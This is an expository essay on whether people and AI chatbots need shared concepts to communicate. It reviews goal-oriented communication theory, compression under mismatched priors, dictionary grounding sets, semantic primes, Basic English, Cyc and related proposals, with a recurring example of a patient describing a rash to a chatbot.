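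Goldreich and colleagues prove that sensing of the right kind is enough to achieve a goal. Suppose that for every server in a class there is a strategy whose sensing function is viable with that server and safe with the whole class, and that the user can list these strategies. Then a single universal strategy achieves the goal with every server in the class. The theorem assumes nothing about the two parties' conceptual schemes, so it is a very clear case of useful communication without shared concepts.

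### Goals that end and goals that don't

Sensing is sufficient, but whether it is also necessary depends on whether the goal ever ends. With a one-shot goal, such as printing a contract before a meeting, the user has to succeed and then stop. Juba's theorem for these goals is that one strategy works with a whole set of servers if and only if some sensing function is safe for the set and viable with every server in it. The "only if" part holds because the user has to decide when to stop. If it reliably stops only after succeeding, its decision to stop is itself a reliable signal of success.

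An unending goal can be an endless series of tasks, which the user achieves if only finitely many of them fail. The user can sometimes do this without feedback. In Goldreich and colleagues' example, the server has to deliver the right message at some point in each session, whatever else it delivers. The user can therefore try one strategy in the first session, the first two in the second, the first three in the third and so on. If the ninth strategy is a good one, every session from the ninth onwards will include a success, though the user will never find out which attempt succeeded. Someone could order lunch this way by making the same request every day in one more language than the day before, as long as the kitchen ignored whatever it didn't understand. The method is unsuitable when a wrong message could do harm, as it could in an order for medicines.

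A user that does rely on sensing, and wants to be able to work with any helpful server, needs checks that a deceptive server could not pass. Juba reports a theorem that a sensing function which is safe with every helpful server is safe with every server, including deceptive ones. The idea of the proof is that if a useless server could fool the sensing function, one could build another server that behaves the same way when messages are short but helps anyone who sends long enough messages. This second server counts as helpful but would fool the sensing function in the same way, so the function would not be safe with every helpful server.

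### A weak questioner and a powerful adviser

Juba and Sudan (2007) began the theory in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* by imagining that an extraterrestrial, Alice, contacts a human, Bob, by radio. Bob can compute only what an ordinary computer could in a reasonable time, and he has a yes-or-no question that is too hard for him. Alice can answer it, but they have no language in common.

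Bob tries the possible interpretations of Alice one at a time, so he needs a way to tell when one is wrong. Juba and Sudan's solution uses interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier asks a powerful prover a series of partly random questions and accepts a claim only if the answers pass certain tests. If the claim is false, the prover is very unlikely to get it accepted, whatever she says. A wrong interpretation of Alice is therefore very unlikely to give Bob a wrong answer. Her replies, interpreted that way, fail the tests, and he moves on to the next interpretation.

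This works for problems in a class called PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory if it has unlimited time. (One example is working out who would win a game of Hex on a large board if both sides played perfectly.) It does not work for harder problems if the possible Alices are varied enough, because for any method Bob might use, one of them would help somebody else but mislead him. Bob could solve exactly the same problems if he understood Alice perfectly but didn't trust her.

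Critics objected that this covers only computational goals, and that few servers are as powerful as Alice. Goldreich and colleagues' general theory answers both objections, since it also covers goals like printing, where the printer can be a much weaker computer than the one that sends it pages. But the early case is arguably more relevant to AI. Someone who consults a system that knows far more than she does is in Bob's position. If she can check the system's answers, she can benefit from them without sharing its concepts.

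### The price of guessing

We can measure the disadvantage of starting without a common language by counting wrong guesses. Suppose a printer accepts exactly one of 1,024 equally likely formats, each described by 10 bits. The computer tries them in random order, without repeats, and detects at once whether each attempt has worked. The right format is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so the average number of tries is (1 + 1,024)/2 = 512.5.

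Now suppose the makers of the computer and the printer share conventions that fix 7 of the 10 bits. That leaves 2³ = 8 formats, and the average number of tries falls to (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. Fixing 70% of the bits therefore eliminates more than 99% of the tries.

Even a cleverer user would generally need such a core. Goldreich and colleagues consider servers that ignore every message unless it begins with a particular password of ℓ bits. A user who doesn't know the password learns from each failure only that one more password is wrong. They prove that for every user strategy, some password leads to at least 2^((ℓ−3)/2) errors on average. If the referee gives a verdict in every round, their argument yields a higher minimum of 2^(ℓ−2), or 256 errors for a 10-bit password. Similarly, the time Bob needs grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program for interpreting Alice, unless PSPACE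 problems are much easier than almost everyone believes.

Ten bits is very little. A program for translating between two human languages would need far more than 100 bits, and even 100 bits would take about 6 × 10²⁹ tries on average. Goldreich and colleagues say they don't recommend building systems that work this way, and that they wanted to show it was possible.

According to Juba, any improvement depends on some knowledge of the server and what it requires of users. If the server was designed for a certain population of users, and the user has a roughly correct idea of that population, the search can take only a little longer than a typical member would need. A user may also know that the new language is a small modification of an old one. When a computer network changes its message format, for example, a device could keep the old format and search only for a short "patch" that converts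 it into the new one. This is close to the shared-core proposal, because the device relies on what has stayed the same and searches only for the differences.

Richer feedback helps too. If the printer reported which of the 10 bits were wrong, the computer would need at most two tries.

The shared core might be wrong. The printer's makers may have used different conventions, in which case the right format isn't among the eight. The computer can allow for this by trying those eight first and then the other 1,016. If the core is wrong, the average is 8 + (1 + 1,016)/2 = 516.5 tries, only 4 more than for a blind search. More generally, Goldreich and colleagues advise putting the most likely strategy at the top of the list. This order saves a lot of time when the belief behind it is correct and does little harm when the belief is false, but only if the user can see that it has failed.

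### Goals the user cannot check

Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, distinguish what a user wants from what the user can observe. The owner of a printer might want it to print every future page correctly, but she can check only the pages it has already printed. They prove, roughly, that a user can achieve a goal with an unknown partner if and only if the user can verify some related goal that is sufficient for the original one.

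Such a goal is hard to find for the patient's instruction about a serious rash. On most days the right response is to do nothing, and a chatbot with the wrong idea of *serious* will also do nothing. She could ask it to judge other rashes, but that would test only the cases she thought of. She may not be able to tell whether the chatbot understood her until the infection is obvious.

By then it may be too late, and the theory mostly leaves out cases like this. Its main theorem for unending goals applies only to servers with which some user could still succeed, whatever has gone wrong before. A printer that wastes paper when it receives the wrong format can meet this condition, but one that breaks down permanently cannot. The basic theorem also allows any finite number of failures. To limit that number, Goldreich and colleagues need a sensing function that signals failure promptly. Most people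 can tolerate a few spoiled pages while a computer works out the format, but they would not want a chatbot to miss a few infections while it learns what *serious* means.

The problem remains if we treat the chatbot as the user and the patient as the server, who can tell the chatbot what she wants. The chatbot would then need a sensing function. The obvious signal is whether the patient seems satisfied, but that signal isn't safe, and neither is a rater's approval during training.

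### Success without knowing what the other party meant

A user that can check everything it cares about may still not learn what the other party meant. Juba and Sudan imagine a translator who gives Alice and Bob rules for talking to each other that are flawless except that they consistently swap pairs of words such as "left" and "right". Unless Alice and Bob have some way to detect the swap, their conversation will make complete sense to both of them. Juba and Sudan count such a conversation as a success because neither party could distinguish it from a correctly translated one, but they warn that Bob can get his answers without having learned Alice's language. Juba adds that Quine's indeterminacy of translation rules out a fully general solution to the problem of learning a partner's code.

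This is a reasonable standard for conversation alone. A chatbot that swapped "left" and "right" could still give a patient equally good advice about ice and rest for her left knee. But the swap would matter if the chatbot wrote to her surgeon, who might then operate on the wrong knee.

The universal strategy leads the user to an interpretation that has worked on its tasks so far. If two interpretations agree on all of those tasks but would lead to different actions on the next one, the user has no reason to prefer either. Given an unending series of tasks and a good sensing function, the user would eventually notice that its interpretation was wrong and change it, but only after another failure.

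### A shared language and different expectations

People and chatbots usually share a language, such as English. In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011) study a milder problem, in which the speaker and the listener share a dictionary but differ over what the speaker is likely to mean. The dictionary links each expression to one or more possible meanings, and the listener chooses the one that seems most probable. The speaker can therefore use a short, ambiguous expression if they can predict which meaning the listener will choose.

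Let p(m) be the probability that the speaker assigns to meaning m before sending anything, and let q(m) be the listener's probability for it. The two sets of probabilities are α-close, for some number α ≥ 1, if for every meaning m

p(m) ≤ α·q(m) and q(m) ≤ α·p(m).

In other words, the probabilities the two parties assign to any meaning differ by at most a factor of α. If α is 1, their expectations are identical, and if α is 4, the probabilities differ by at most a factor of four.

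In the coding scheme, the dictionary assigns each meaning one random string of bits of every length, so several meanings will often share the same short string. The speaker sends the shortest string for which the speaker considers the intended meaning more than α² times as probable as any other meaning with that string. The factor is α² because the listener may think the intended meaning α times less probable than the speaker does, and a rival meaning α times more probable.

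Suppose the patient wants to say that the rash is covering more of her arm. She could write "It's spreading", but that could also mean that her family are catching it. She gives the first meaning a probability of 60% and the second 5%. With a fourfold mismatch, the chatbot might give the first only 15% and the second 20%, and so choose the wrong one. The scheme requires her probability for the intended meaning to be more than 16 times her probability for the other. Here it is only 12 times, so she should send something longer, such as "It's spreading up my arm". If she gave the second meaning only 3%, the short version would be safe, because the chatbot would give that meaning at most 12% and the first at least 15%.

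Juba and colleagues prove that the average length of a message in this scheme is at most

H(p) + 2 lg(α) + 2

bits. Here lg is the logarithm to base 2, and H(p) is the entropy of the speaker's probabilities, which is the sum of p(m) lg(1/p(m)) over all meanings. It is roughly the average number of bits the speaker would need if the listener had exactly the same expectations. For a fourfold mismatch, lg(4) = 2, so the mismatch adds 2 × 2 = 4 bits to the bound. They also note that no scheme that copes with every α-close pair can do better than H(p) + lg(α) for all p. For some speakers, then, at least 2 extra bits are unavoidable at a fourfold mismatch. Juba and colleagues leave it open whether any scheme achieves that lower figure.

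Handling this mismatch takes far less work than searching for the printer's format, mainly because the speaker and the listener share the whole dictionary. Doubling the mismatch adds only 2 bits to the bound on the average message length, while one more unknown bit in the format roughly doubles the number of tries.

A missing concept is much worse than a mismatched expectation. If the chatbot has no concept for what the patient means, it in effect gives that meaning a probability of zero, and no value of α is large enough. A longer string from the dictionary can't help, because the chatbot never chooses a meaning it doesn't have. The patient would have to explain the meaning using concepts the chatbot does have, which is a different process from the one in the model.

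The speaker also has to know α in advance. If she underestimates it, the chatbot may choose the wrong meaning without either of them noticing. For computers and printers, Juba and colleagues suggest starting with a small α, checking whether the document arrived correctly, and trying again with a larger α if it didn't. So a speaker and listener who don't know the size of their mismatch need feedback, as does the user with an unknown server.

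The model also treats all misunderstandings as equally bad, which Juba and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Their example is a sentence from a reference letter, "you would be lucky to get him to work for you", which can be read as high praise or as a warning. When a possible misunderstanding is that serious, a speaker should use more words than the formula requires.

### Necessity and efficiency

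The goal-oriented results are good evidence that two parties can get things done together without sharing concepts at the start. A computer that has found the right format for a printer has only acquired a way of dealing with the printer. One could object, with some reason, that the two now share the format, so sharing was necessary after all. But the case of "left" and "right" shows that such a method can succeed while the two parties still mean different things. For one-shot goals, at least, the user does need a way of telling whether it has succeeded, which the patient lacks when she asks for an appointment if the rash gets serious.

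Sharing concepts makes communication much more efficient, and the first few shared concepts help the most. In the printer example, sharing 7 of the 10 bits saves 508 tries on average, and sharing the other 3 saves only another 3.5. If concepts were interchangeable, as these bits are, sharing a limited core of them would provide most of the benefit of sharing them all. But it matters which concepts are shared. A patient and a chatbot that shared only the names of colours would struggle to use them to explain *itch*.

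## How small a set of shared concepts could be

If a patient and a chatbot can explain missing words to each other, they only need to share a core of concepts large enough to build the rest. Dictionaries are a natural place to look for such a core because they define every word using other words. But as Harnad pointed out, a reader who knew none of the words could follow the definitions forever without learning anything. So how many words must a reader learn some other way before definitions can supply the rest?

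### A dictionary of nine words

Suppose a dictionary contains only these entries:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| not | opposite |
| opposite | not |
| big | not small |
| small | not big |
| tame | not wild |
| wild | not tame |
| dog | tame wolf |
| wolf | wild dog |
| puppy | small dog |

In *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009), Picard, Blondin Massé and colleagues explain their method with a toy dictionary much like this one. They draw an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define, so here *small* and *dog* would each have an arrow to *puppy*. The result is a directed graph. A reader can learn a word from its definition once they know all the words whose arrows point to it.

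No definition uses *puppy*, so knowing it doesn't help anyone learn another word, and we can remove it. In a larger dictionary, this would leave other words that no remaining definition uses, and we would keep removing such words until every word left appears in a definition. The remaining words are the dictionary's Kernel. Here we remove only *puppy*, which leaves a Kernel of eight words.

The Kernel is enough to define every other word, but it is bigger than it needs to be. Its words form four loops: *not* and *opposite*, *big* and *small*, *tame* and *wild*, *dog* and *wolf*. A reader who knows neither word in a loop can't learn either from the dictionary, so they need at least four words, one per loop. Four are enough, because someone who knows *not*, *big*, *tame* and *dog* can work out *opposite*, *small* and *wild*, and then *wolf* and *puppy*. These four words are a minimal grounding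 set, meaning a set of the smallest size that lets a reader learn all the other words from their definitions. Either word in each loop will do, so this dictionary has 2⁴ = 16 such sets.

The Kernel also has an inner part, called the Core. Following the arrows leads from any word in the Core to any other, and no definition in the Core uses a word from outside it. In the toy dictionary the Core is *not* and *opposite*. The other six words are Satellites, small clusters whose definitions depend on words elsewhere in the Kernel. (This Core is a feature of a dictionary, and has nothing to do with whether two parties share anything.)

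### Four real dictionaries

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) applied this method to four English dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*.

| | Cambridge | Longman | Merriam-Webster | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words analysed | 25,132 | 31,026 | 91,388 | 85,195 |
| Kernel | 2,241 | 2,326 | 10,955 | 9,802 |
| Core | 2,009 | 1,786 | 7,977 | 6,392 |
| Satellites | 232 | 540 | 2,978 | 3,410 |
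| Minimal grounding set | 373 | 452 | 1,396 | 1,094 |

The Kernel is about a tenth of each dictionary, and the minimal grounding set is between 1% and 2%. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for people with limited English, and their editors aimed to define everything using only 2,000 common words, but didn't quite succeed. In principle, a reader of the Cambridge dictionary could start with fewer than 400 words and learn the rest from definitions.

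Finding a Kernel is easy, but nobody knows a quick way to find a minimal grounding set in every graph. The team's software found exact answers for the two smaller dictionaries. For the two larger ones, several days of computing produced sets that were nearly as small as possible.

The counts are somewhat too low because the team used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order and grammatical words such as *if* and *off*. A reader with 373 words would also need some grammar, and still wouldn't know the words' other meanings, such as *bank* for the side of a river.

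On average, people learn the Kernel's Core words youngest and use them most often, followed by its Satellite words and then the rest of the dictionary. Satellite words are the most concrete, while Core words are about as abstract as words outside the Kernel. The team acknowledges that none of these differences is very big. Their text and one of their captions are also inconsistent about whether the Core words in a minimal grounding set are more or less concrete than other Core words, so we shouldn't assume that the smallest sets consist of words for things one can point at, like *apple* and *dog*.

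### The trouble with the smallest set

A minimal grounding set would make a poor shared core, partly because there are so many possible sets. In the toy dictionary, *opposite*, *small*, *wild* and *wolf* can define the other words as well as *not*, *big*, *tame* and *dog* can, and the two sets have no word in common. Two parties could therefore each know enough words to define all the rest, but start from completely different ones. They could reach each other's words by definition, but only as accurately as the definitions allowed.

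A minimal set also has no redundancy. If a reader who relies on *not*, *big*, *tame* and *dog* loses *not*, they can't recover any of the other six words and are left with three. Real definitions overlap more than these do, but every word in a minimal set is still necessary, because otherwise the set could be smaller. A core designed for a patient and a chatbot should therefore include extra words, so that each has more than one way to explain something.

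Some mistakes are consistent with the definitions. Suppose a learner thinks *big* means small and *small* means big. Both definitions remain true, since each word is still the opposite of the other, and the learner will believe that a puppy is a large dog. The learner could also swap *tame* and *wild*, as long as they swapped *dog* and *wolf* too. The translator who swaps "left" and "right" makes the same kind of mistake. Rereading the definitions would not correct the mistake about size, but seeing one puppy would.

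Even a correct definition can leave out much of a word's meaning. The toy dictionary's definition of *puppy* also fits an elderly chihuahua, and the one that Picard and colleagues use defines both *apple* and *tomato* as "red fruit". Real lexicographers write better definitions, but they write for readers who already know a great deal about dogs and fruit. The Cyc project tried to write out this sort of everyday knowledge by hand for computers.

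### Semantic primes

The size of a minimal grounding set depends on how a dictionary's editors wrote their definitions. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka wanted a core set of meanings that didn't depend on this. Since the early 1970s, she and her colleagues have looked for semantic primes, meanings that nobody can paraphrase in simpler terms and that every language can express. The current list has about 65 of them, including *someone*, *do*, *happen*, *want*, *know*, *good*, *bad*, *not* and *because*. The primes and the rules for combining them make up the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, or NSM.

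Wierzbicka's main collaborator, Cliff Goddard, has an argument that a core of this kind must exist:

1. A natural language can express the meanings of all its own words.
2. A proper definition uses only meanings simpler than the one it defines, so definitions can't go round in loops.
3. Chains of simpler and simpler definitions must therefore end in meanings that have no definition.
4. So every language contains a mini-language of indefinable meanings that can express whatever the full language can.

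Goddard grants that one could dispute the first premise. The second premise would rule out most of the toy dictionary, and NSM deals with *big* and *small* by counting both as primes. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that each language has a core. The claim that all languages have the same core needs evidence from many languages.

Wierzbicka's first list, in 1972, had 14 semantic primes. In *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, she says her move to the Australian National University in 1973 led to work on Aboriginal languages, Chinese, Ewe and Mbula, and eventually to a much longer list. *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* (Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) reports that linguists have now found the primes in more than 90 languages. That is impressive, though people speak roughly 7,000 languages.

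Boas (2025), in *Semantic frames as an empirical metalanguage for linguistic analysis*, considers the universality of the primes unsettled. Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, is the usual counterexample because Daniel Everett reported that it has no words for *one* or *two*, both of which are on the NSM list. In some cases, defenders of NSM can reply that a word has several senses and only one has to match the prime. According to Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017), for example, FEEL and HEAR share a word in some languages. This reply may well be right, but it makes the claim of universality harder to refute, since linguists then have to decide when one word has two meanings.

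Boas also looks at two sample definitions. In one, to stroll is roughly to go somewhere by doing something with one's legs, slowly and because one wants to, and to feel something good. The definition of jogging is much the same, except that the person goes faster and wants to be healthy. Boas objects that many people jog because it makes them feel good, and that someone can jog over to a picnic table without thinking about their health. *Slow* also isn't a prime, and it isn't obvious how to define it with the primes available. English has many other verbs for moving on foot, such as *limp*, *trudge*, *tiptoe* and *swagger*, and definitions that distinguished them all would be very long.

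A rough definition of *rash* in primes might be: "Something bad is happening in one part of someone's body. People can see it. Because of this, this someone feels something bad in this part, and wants to touch it." This captures part of the meaning, but it also fits a mosquito bite, a sunburn and a stubbed toe. It can't include the redness of the skin, because the list of primes contains no colours.

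Sixty-five words can be combined in enough ways to give tens of thousands of meanings a separate string each. There are 65 × 65 × 65 = 274,625 strings of three primes, about 11 times the number of words analysed in the Cambridge dictionary. The difficulty is that the words in a string already have meanings, and very few strings mean anything like "rash".

In practice, NSM linguists use more than the primes. Goddard (2016), in *Semantic molecules and their role in NSM lexical definitions*, says that many of their definitions rely crucially on "molecules", meanings that can be broken down into primes but work as units inside other definitions. Griffith University's *Semantic molecules* gives the example of *bird*, which is part of the definitions of *sparrow* and *eagle*. Without molecules, definitions would quickly become very long. A definition in one of the dictionaries that Picard and colleagues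 analysed uses about 12 different words on average. If each of those words were replaced by a definition of the same length, the result would have 12 × 12 = 144 words, and a second round would bring it to 1,728.

In *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, a 1995 thesis on how computers might interpret noun compounds, Mark Lauer accepts that a finite set of elements could represent meaning but argues that it would need thousands of them. That seems about right for a core that people could use, if molecules count. Minimal English, the practical offshoot of NSM, also goes beyond NSM's 65 primes. According to Griffith University's *The Vocabulary of Minimal English*, its users can explain difficult new words with existing ones, and can simply add local words such as *kava* in the Pacific or *seal* in the Arctic. A patient and a chatbot would need something much closer to this than to a fixed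 list.

### Basic English

C. K. Ogden, an English writer on language, wanted an international second language that people could learn quickly. In 1930 he published Basic English, which has a core of 850 words. Six hundred name things, 150 name qualities and 100 have grammatical functions. Only 18 of the 850 are verbs.

Ogden kept the number of verbs small by combining them with other words, so that *enter* became *go in* and *tolerate* became *put up with*. Critics pointed out that learners can't work out the meaning of *put up with* from *put*, *up* and *with*. They have to memorise the phrase separately, so the real vocabulary is larger than 850 words. Basic also needed extra words for special subjects. The Basic English translation of the Bible added 150, for a total of 1,000.

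Basic English can express nearly everything, but often at length. It has no word for *rash*, though "red marks on the skin" would do. An itch might be "a feeling that gives you a desire to give your skin a rub". In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt joked that in Basic English, Winston Churchill's "blood, toil, tears and sweat" would have become "blood, work, eye water and face water". Roosevelt's version refers to more or less the same four things, but it loses the original's power to inspire people in a war.

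Including a word among the 850 of Basic English doesn't ensure that two parties apply it to the same cases. *Serious* is on the list, for example. A patient could ask a chatbot, using only Basic English, to act if the red marks got serious, and the chatbot could still judge seriousness by how much skin the marks covered.

### Definitions written by language models

An NSM linguist may spend weeks or months on one definition. Baartmans and colleagues tried to get language models to write these definitions. A model receives a word and a few sentences containing it, and has to paraphrase the word in primes.

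The researchers also needed a way to mark the results automatically. They first scored how closely each definition kept to the primes, with the formula

10 × (primes − molecules) / total words,

where "molecules" covers any word that is neither a prime nor a common grammatical word. A 20-word definition with 14 primes and 2 molecules would score 10 × 12/20 = 6. They then tested whether the definition captured the meaning. They hid the word in a vague passage and asked three other language models to guess it, with and without the definition. A good definition should make the right word much more probable. They adjusted this score to penalise padding and to reward definitions that still worked when they removed part of the passage. The combined score had a maximum of 100, and a definition that contained the word itself got zero.

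Researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write more than 440,000 definitions and kept about 44,000 of the best. They used these to train two small models, which they called DeepNSM, and tested them on 149 other words. The larger model did best, averaging 24.6 out of 100, while OpenAI's much bigger GPT-4o got 22.9. About 64% of the words in the larger DeepNSM model's definitions were primes. GPT-4o's definition of *rough* sounded more like one of *pointy*. Today's models would probably do better, but a score of 24.6 is far from showing that primes can replace a vocabulary.

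Ordinary dictionary definitions scored only 13.4 overall because they use few primes, but they scored 12.1 on the guessing test, where DeepNSM's best model scored 7.3. Baartmans and colleagues call this result misleading because a dictionary definition can give away the answer by repeating the word. However, only 10% of the definitions did so. Most of the gap is more likely due to ordinary words being more informative than primes.

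The results on translation are more encouraging. The researchers used Google Translate to translate definitions into five languages with little training data, such as Kinyarwanda and Dinka, and back into English, then measured how close the result was in meaning to the original. For Kinyarwanda, the ordinary definitions scored 79.6 out of 100 and those from DeepNSM's best model scored 91.7. The model's definitions also scored higher in the other four languages. This suggests that a message in very simple words keeps more of its meaning in translation. It doesn't show that a Kinyarwanda speaker would know which word the message was defining.

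The guessing test also has a more serious limitation, which is that the models had already learned the hidden words from an enormous amount of text. It therefore measured whether they could identify a familiar word from its definition. Someone who has never come across a rash has to build the concept from a patient's description and then apply it to skin the patient hasn't described. A definition could easily pass the guessing test and still be of little use to that listener.

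### Whether the core needs the senses

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues combine Harnad's point about definitions with their dictionary results to claim that, in principle, a learner would have to connect only the words in one minimal grounding set directly to things. The learner would do this by perceiving members of a category and telling them from everything else, and could learn the remaining 98% or so of the dictionary's words from definitions. They don't think anyone actually learns a language in this order. People mix experience with explanation all their lives, but they have to begin with experience.

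Language is useful because someone who can already recognise mushrooms, stripes and grey can learn from one sentence that the striped grey mushrooms are poisonous, without eating any. Definitions can also convey concepts that nobody could learn by observation. The team invent a "peekaboo-unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes without trace whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. Anyone who understands *horse* and *horn* can understand this definition.

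Harnad's argument shows that a learner needs something besides definitions. The claim that this must be the senses is a further step, and most replies to Harnad challenge it. Social externalists, for instance, would say that a machine can get its meanings from the people whose words it uses.

Another reply concerns the kind of meaning at stake. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential from referential meaning, and sorts positions on language models partly by which kind they grant the models. Inferential meaning consists in what follows from what. A system has some inferential grasp of *rash* if it infers from "she has a rash on her leg" that something is wrong with her skin. If all meaning is inferential, words can get their meaning from one another, and circular definitions are not a problem. But the learner who swapped *big* and *small* had every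 inference right and was still wrong about puppies. A language has far more connections than nine words do, which leaves much less room for such swaps, and a little contact with the world might rule out the rest. That would be a modest version of Harnad's claim, in which a few grounded words are enough to fix the meanings of the others.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, respond to an earlier argument of Søgaard's by arguing that a language model has no semantics at all. They distinguish language as people use it from the inert symbols on a hard drive or in a library book, and describe a language model as a gigantic equation applied to such symbols. They are surely right about the library book, but it is less clear that they are right about a running system that answers questions and books appointments. Describing that system as an equation leaves open whether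 the equation's variables stand for anything.

The dictionary evidence is inconclusive. The words deepest in a dictionary, its Core, are learned youngest, as we would expect if people ground their first words through the senses. But then Core words should also be especially concrete, and they aren't. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues are also puzzled that, within the Satellites, words further from the Core are more concrete yet learned later.

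Suppose Harnad is right. Many current chatbots accept photographs, and one that can reliably sort red patches from other marks meets at least part of his requirement for *red* and *patch*. *Itch*, a word for a feeling, is harder. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think we can teach such words by pointing at outward signs, so that a child learns *glee* from people who look gleeful and have a reason to be. A chatbot could likewise learn that people with itches scratch. But on the researchers' account, the child also relies on having had similar feelings, whereas the chatbot could rely only on the scratching.

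## Modelling people exhaustively or sharing enough concepts with them

A chatbot that has never itched must get its concept of *itch* some other way. People could write the relevant knowledge in by hand, give the machine the rules by which people form concepts, or train it on human writing and see which concepts it learns. A more theoretical approach tries to describe only the step where a listener turns words into thoughts. These approaches differ in how much of the human mind they need to reproduce, and none has turned out quite as its supporters hoped.

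### Writing common sense in by hand

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down, in a form computers could reason with, the things people know but hardly ever say. According to Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, the people who wrote Cyc's rules read random pieces of text, looking for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", for example, "its" refers to the horse. If "head" were replaced with "roof", "its" would refer to the barn. Readers can tell because they know that horses have heads and barns have roofs.

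The rule-writer would then generalise "horses have heads" to "animals have heads", and add that an animal normally has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it. Almost all of Cyc's rules hold only by default, so somebody can add an exception for the hydra. Many also hold only in a particular context. Jedi, for instance, exist in the *Star Wars* context but not in the real-world one.

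Cyc combines these rules to reach conclusions that nobody entered. Suppose it is asked whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has rules that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the parent isn't smiling and derives a contradiction, which gives it an argument that the parent probably is. It can also print every step of its reasoning. Cyc therefore contains a sort of human model, made up of rules of thumb about people in general.

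Lenat reports in *CYC* (1995) that the project had by then taken about 100 person-years and produced roughly 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten rules. By 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years, and Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules and $200 million. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc had enough rules it would start learning by reading, but *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes Liu as saying that the breakthrough never came. Nearly forty years on, the team was still writing rules by hand, and not much faster than at first. These figures give an average of about 10,000 rules per person-year up to 1995 and 15,000 after that.

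Cyc had to contain the right rule and also find it in time. A logic that can express anything we say in English is extremely slow to reason with. To speed it up, Lenat's team used more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, each fast at one kind of problem. They kept a general-purpose one as a last resort until they noticed that it had run out of time on over a million queries in a row. When they switched it off, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

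Cyc did find some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic that let doctors find patients for clinical studies by typing requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." In another project with the clinic, Cyc looked for causal explanations of statistical links between mutations and diseases. One explanation linked a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. It also predicted that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the records.

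But these were specialised jobs, and Cyc was disappointing as a conversation partner. Even Lenat and Marcus concede that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, and that its grasp of English was worse than ChatGPT's. Liu finds no evidence that it ever had general intelligence, and thinks Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is more sympathetic to the approach, but also reports that Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside the company, possibly because it was closed.

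Cyc is good evidence against trying to write down all of common sense by hand. It is weaker evidence against relying on a small core of shared concepts, because Lenat never aimed for one. Still, his team had good reason to stop at a smaller set of concepts if that had worked.

### Giving a machine the human way of forming concepts

In 2015, Sotala proposed having a machine form its own concepts by the same means as people. According to the abstract published by MIRI, Sotala reviews evidence that the human brain generates its concepts with a fairly limited set of rules and mechanisms. If so, a machine with similar rules might arrive at similar concepts, including ones like well-being that nobody can define. The engineers would have to write far less than Cyc's team did, because they would supply only the rules for forming concepts.

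The proposal depends on the difference between defining a concept and specifying it, which confused some readers of *My new paper*, Sotala's forum post announcing the paper. One commenter illustrated the difference with the moon. We can teach someone about the moon by describing it very precisely, or we can point to it and say "that thing", which specifies the concept without defining it. Sotala replied that a rigorous definition would give necessary and sufficient criteria for belonging to the concept, whereas specifying was more general and could include building a system that could learn the concept on its own.

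One of several obstacles Sotala lists is that human thought is embodied. Rules for forming concepts need experiences to apply to, and a machine with all the right rules but no skin would have no itches to group into a concept.

Evolution may also have influenced how people think. For example, if people find rashes disgusting partly because avoiding infection helped their ancestors survive, then the concept *disgusting* may group things in a way that a general-purpose learner would never come up with.

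Concepts are also social. Whether a rash is *serious* depends partly on what doctors, employers and schools treat as serious, and a machine that learned by itself would miss this. Finally, someone would have to compare the machine's concepts with people's to check whether the approach had worked.

The abstract Sotala first posted called these "possible complications". A reader pointed out that the paper treated them as core problems, and the version MIRI published calls them "major challenges". The reader had a point. An engineer could try to overcome the first three obstacles by giving the machine a body, some of our evolutionary inheritance and an upbringing among people, but each addition would bring the project closer to building an artificial human, which an approach based on a few simple rules was supposed to avoid.

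The proposal also assumes that the machine needs concepts like ours. Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (2016) gives the summary of a research project for which Sotala was recommended $20,000. The summary states this assumption explicitly, saying that AI systems can respect human values only if they understand them, and that understanding them requires similar concepts.

### Modelling the point where words become thoughts

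John Wentworth and David Lorell try to model semantics without a theory of how the brain forms concepts. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, they imagine a listener called Alice whose picture of the world is a large set of variables, with probabilities for the values each might take. Carol is telling her a story and says, "And then the fox jumped!" A part of Alice's mind that Wentworth and Lorell call the semantics box turns these words into a value for one or more of her variables, such as "what the fox did = jumped". Alice then updates the rest of her picture to fit.

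They accept that a complete account of the box would probably need a full human-like model of the world, since it would have to give the right output for any text. But even without such a model, we can ask the easier question of what sorts of thing can come out of the box at all.

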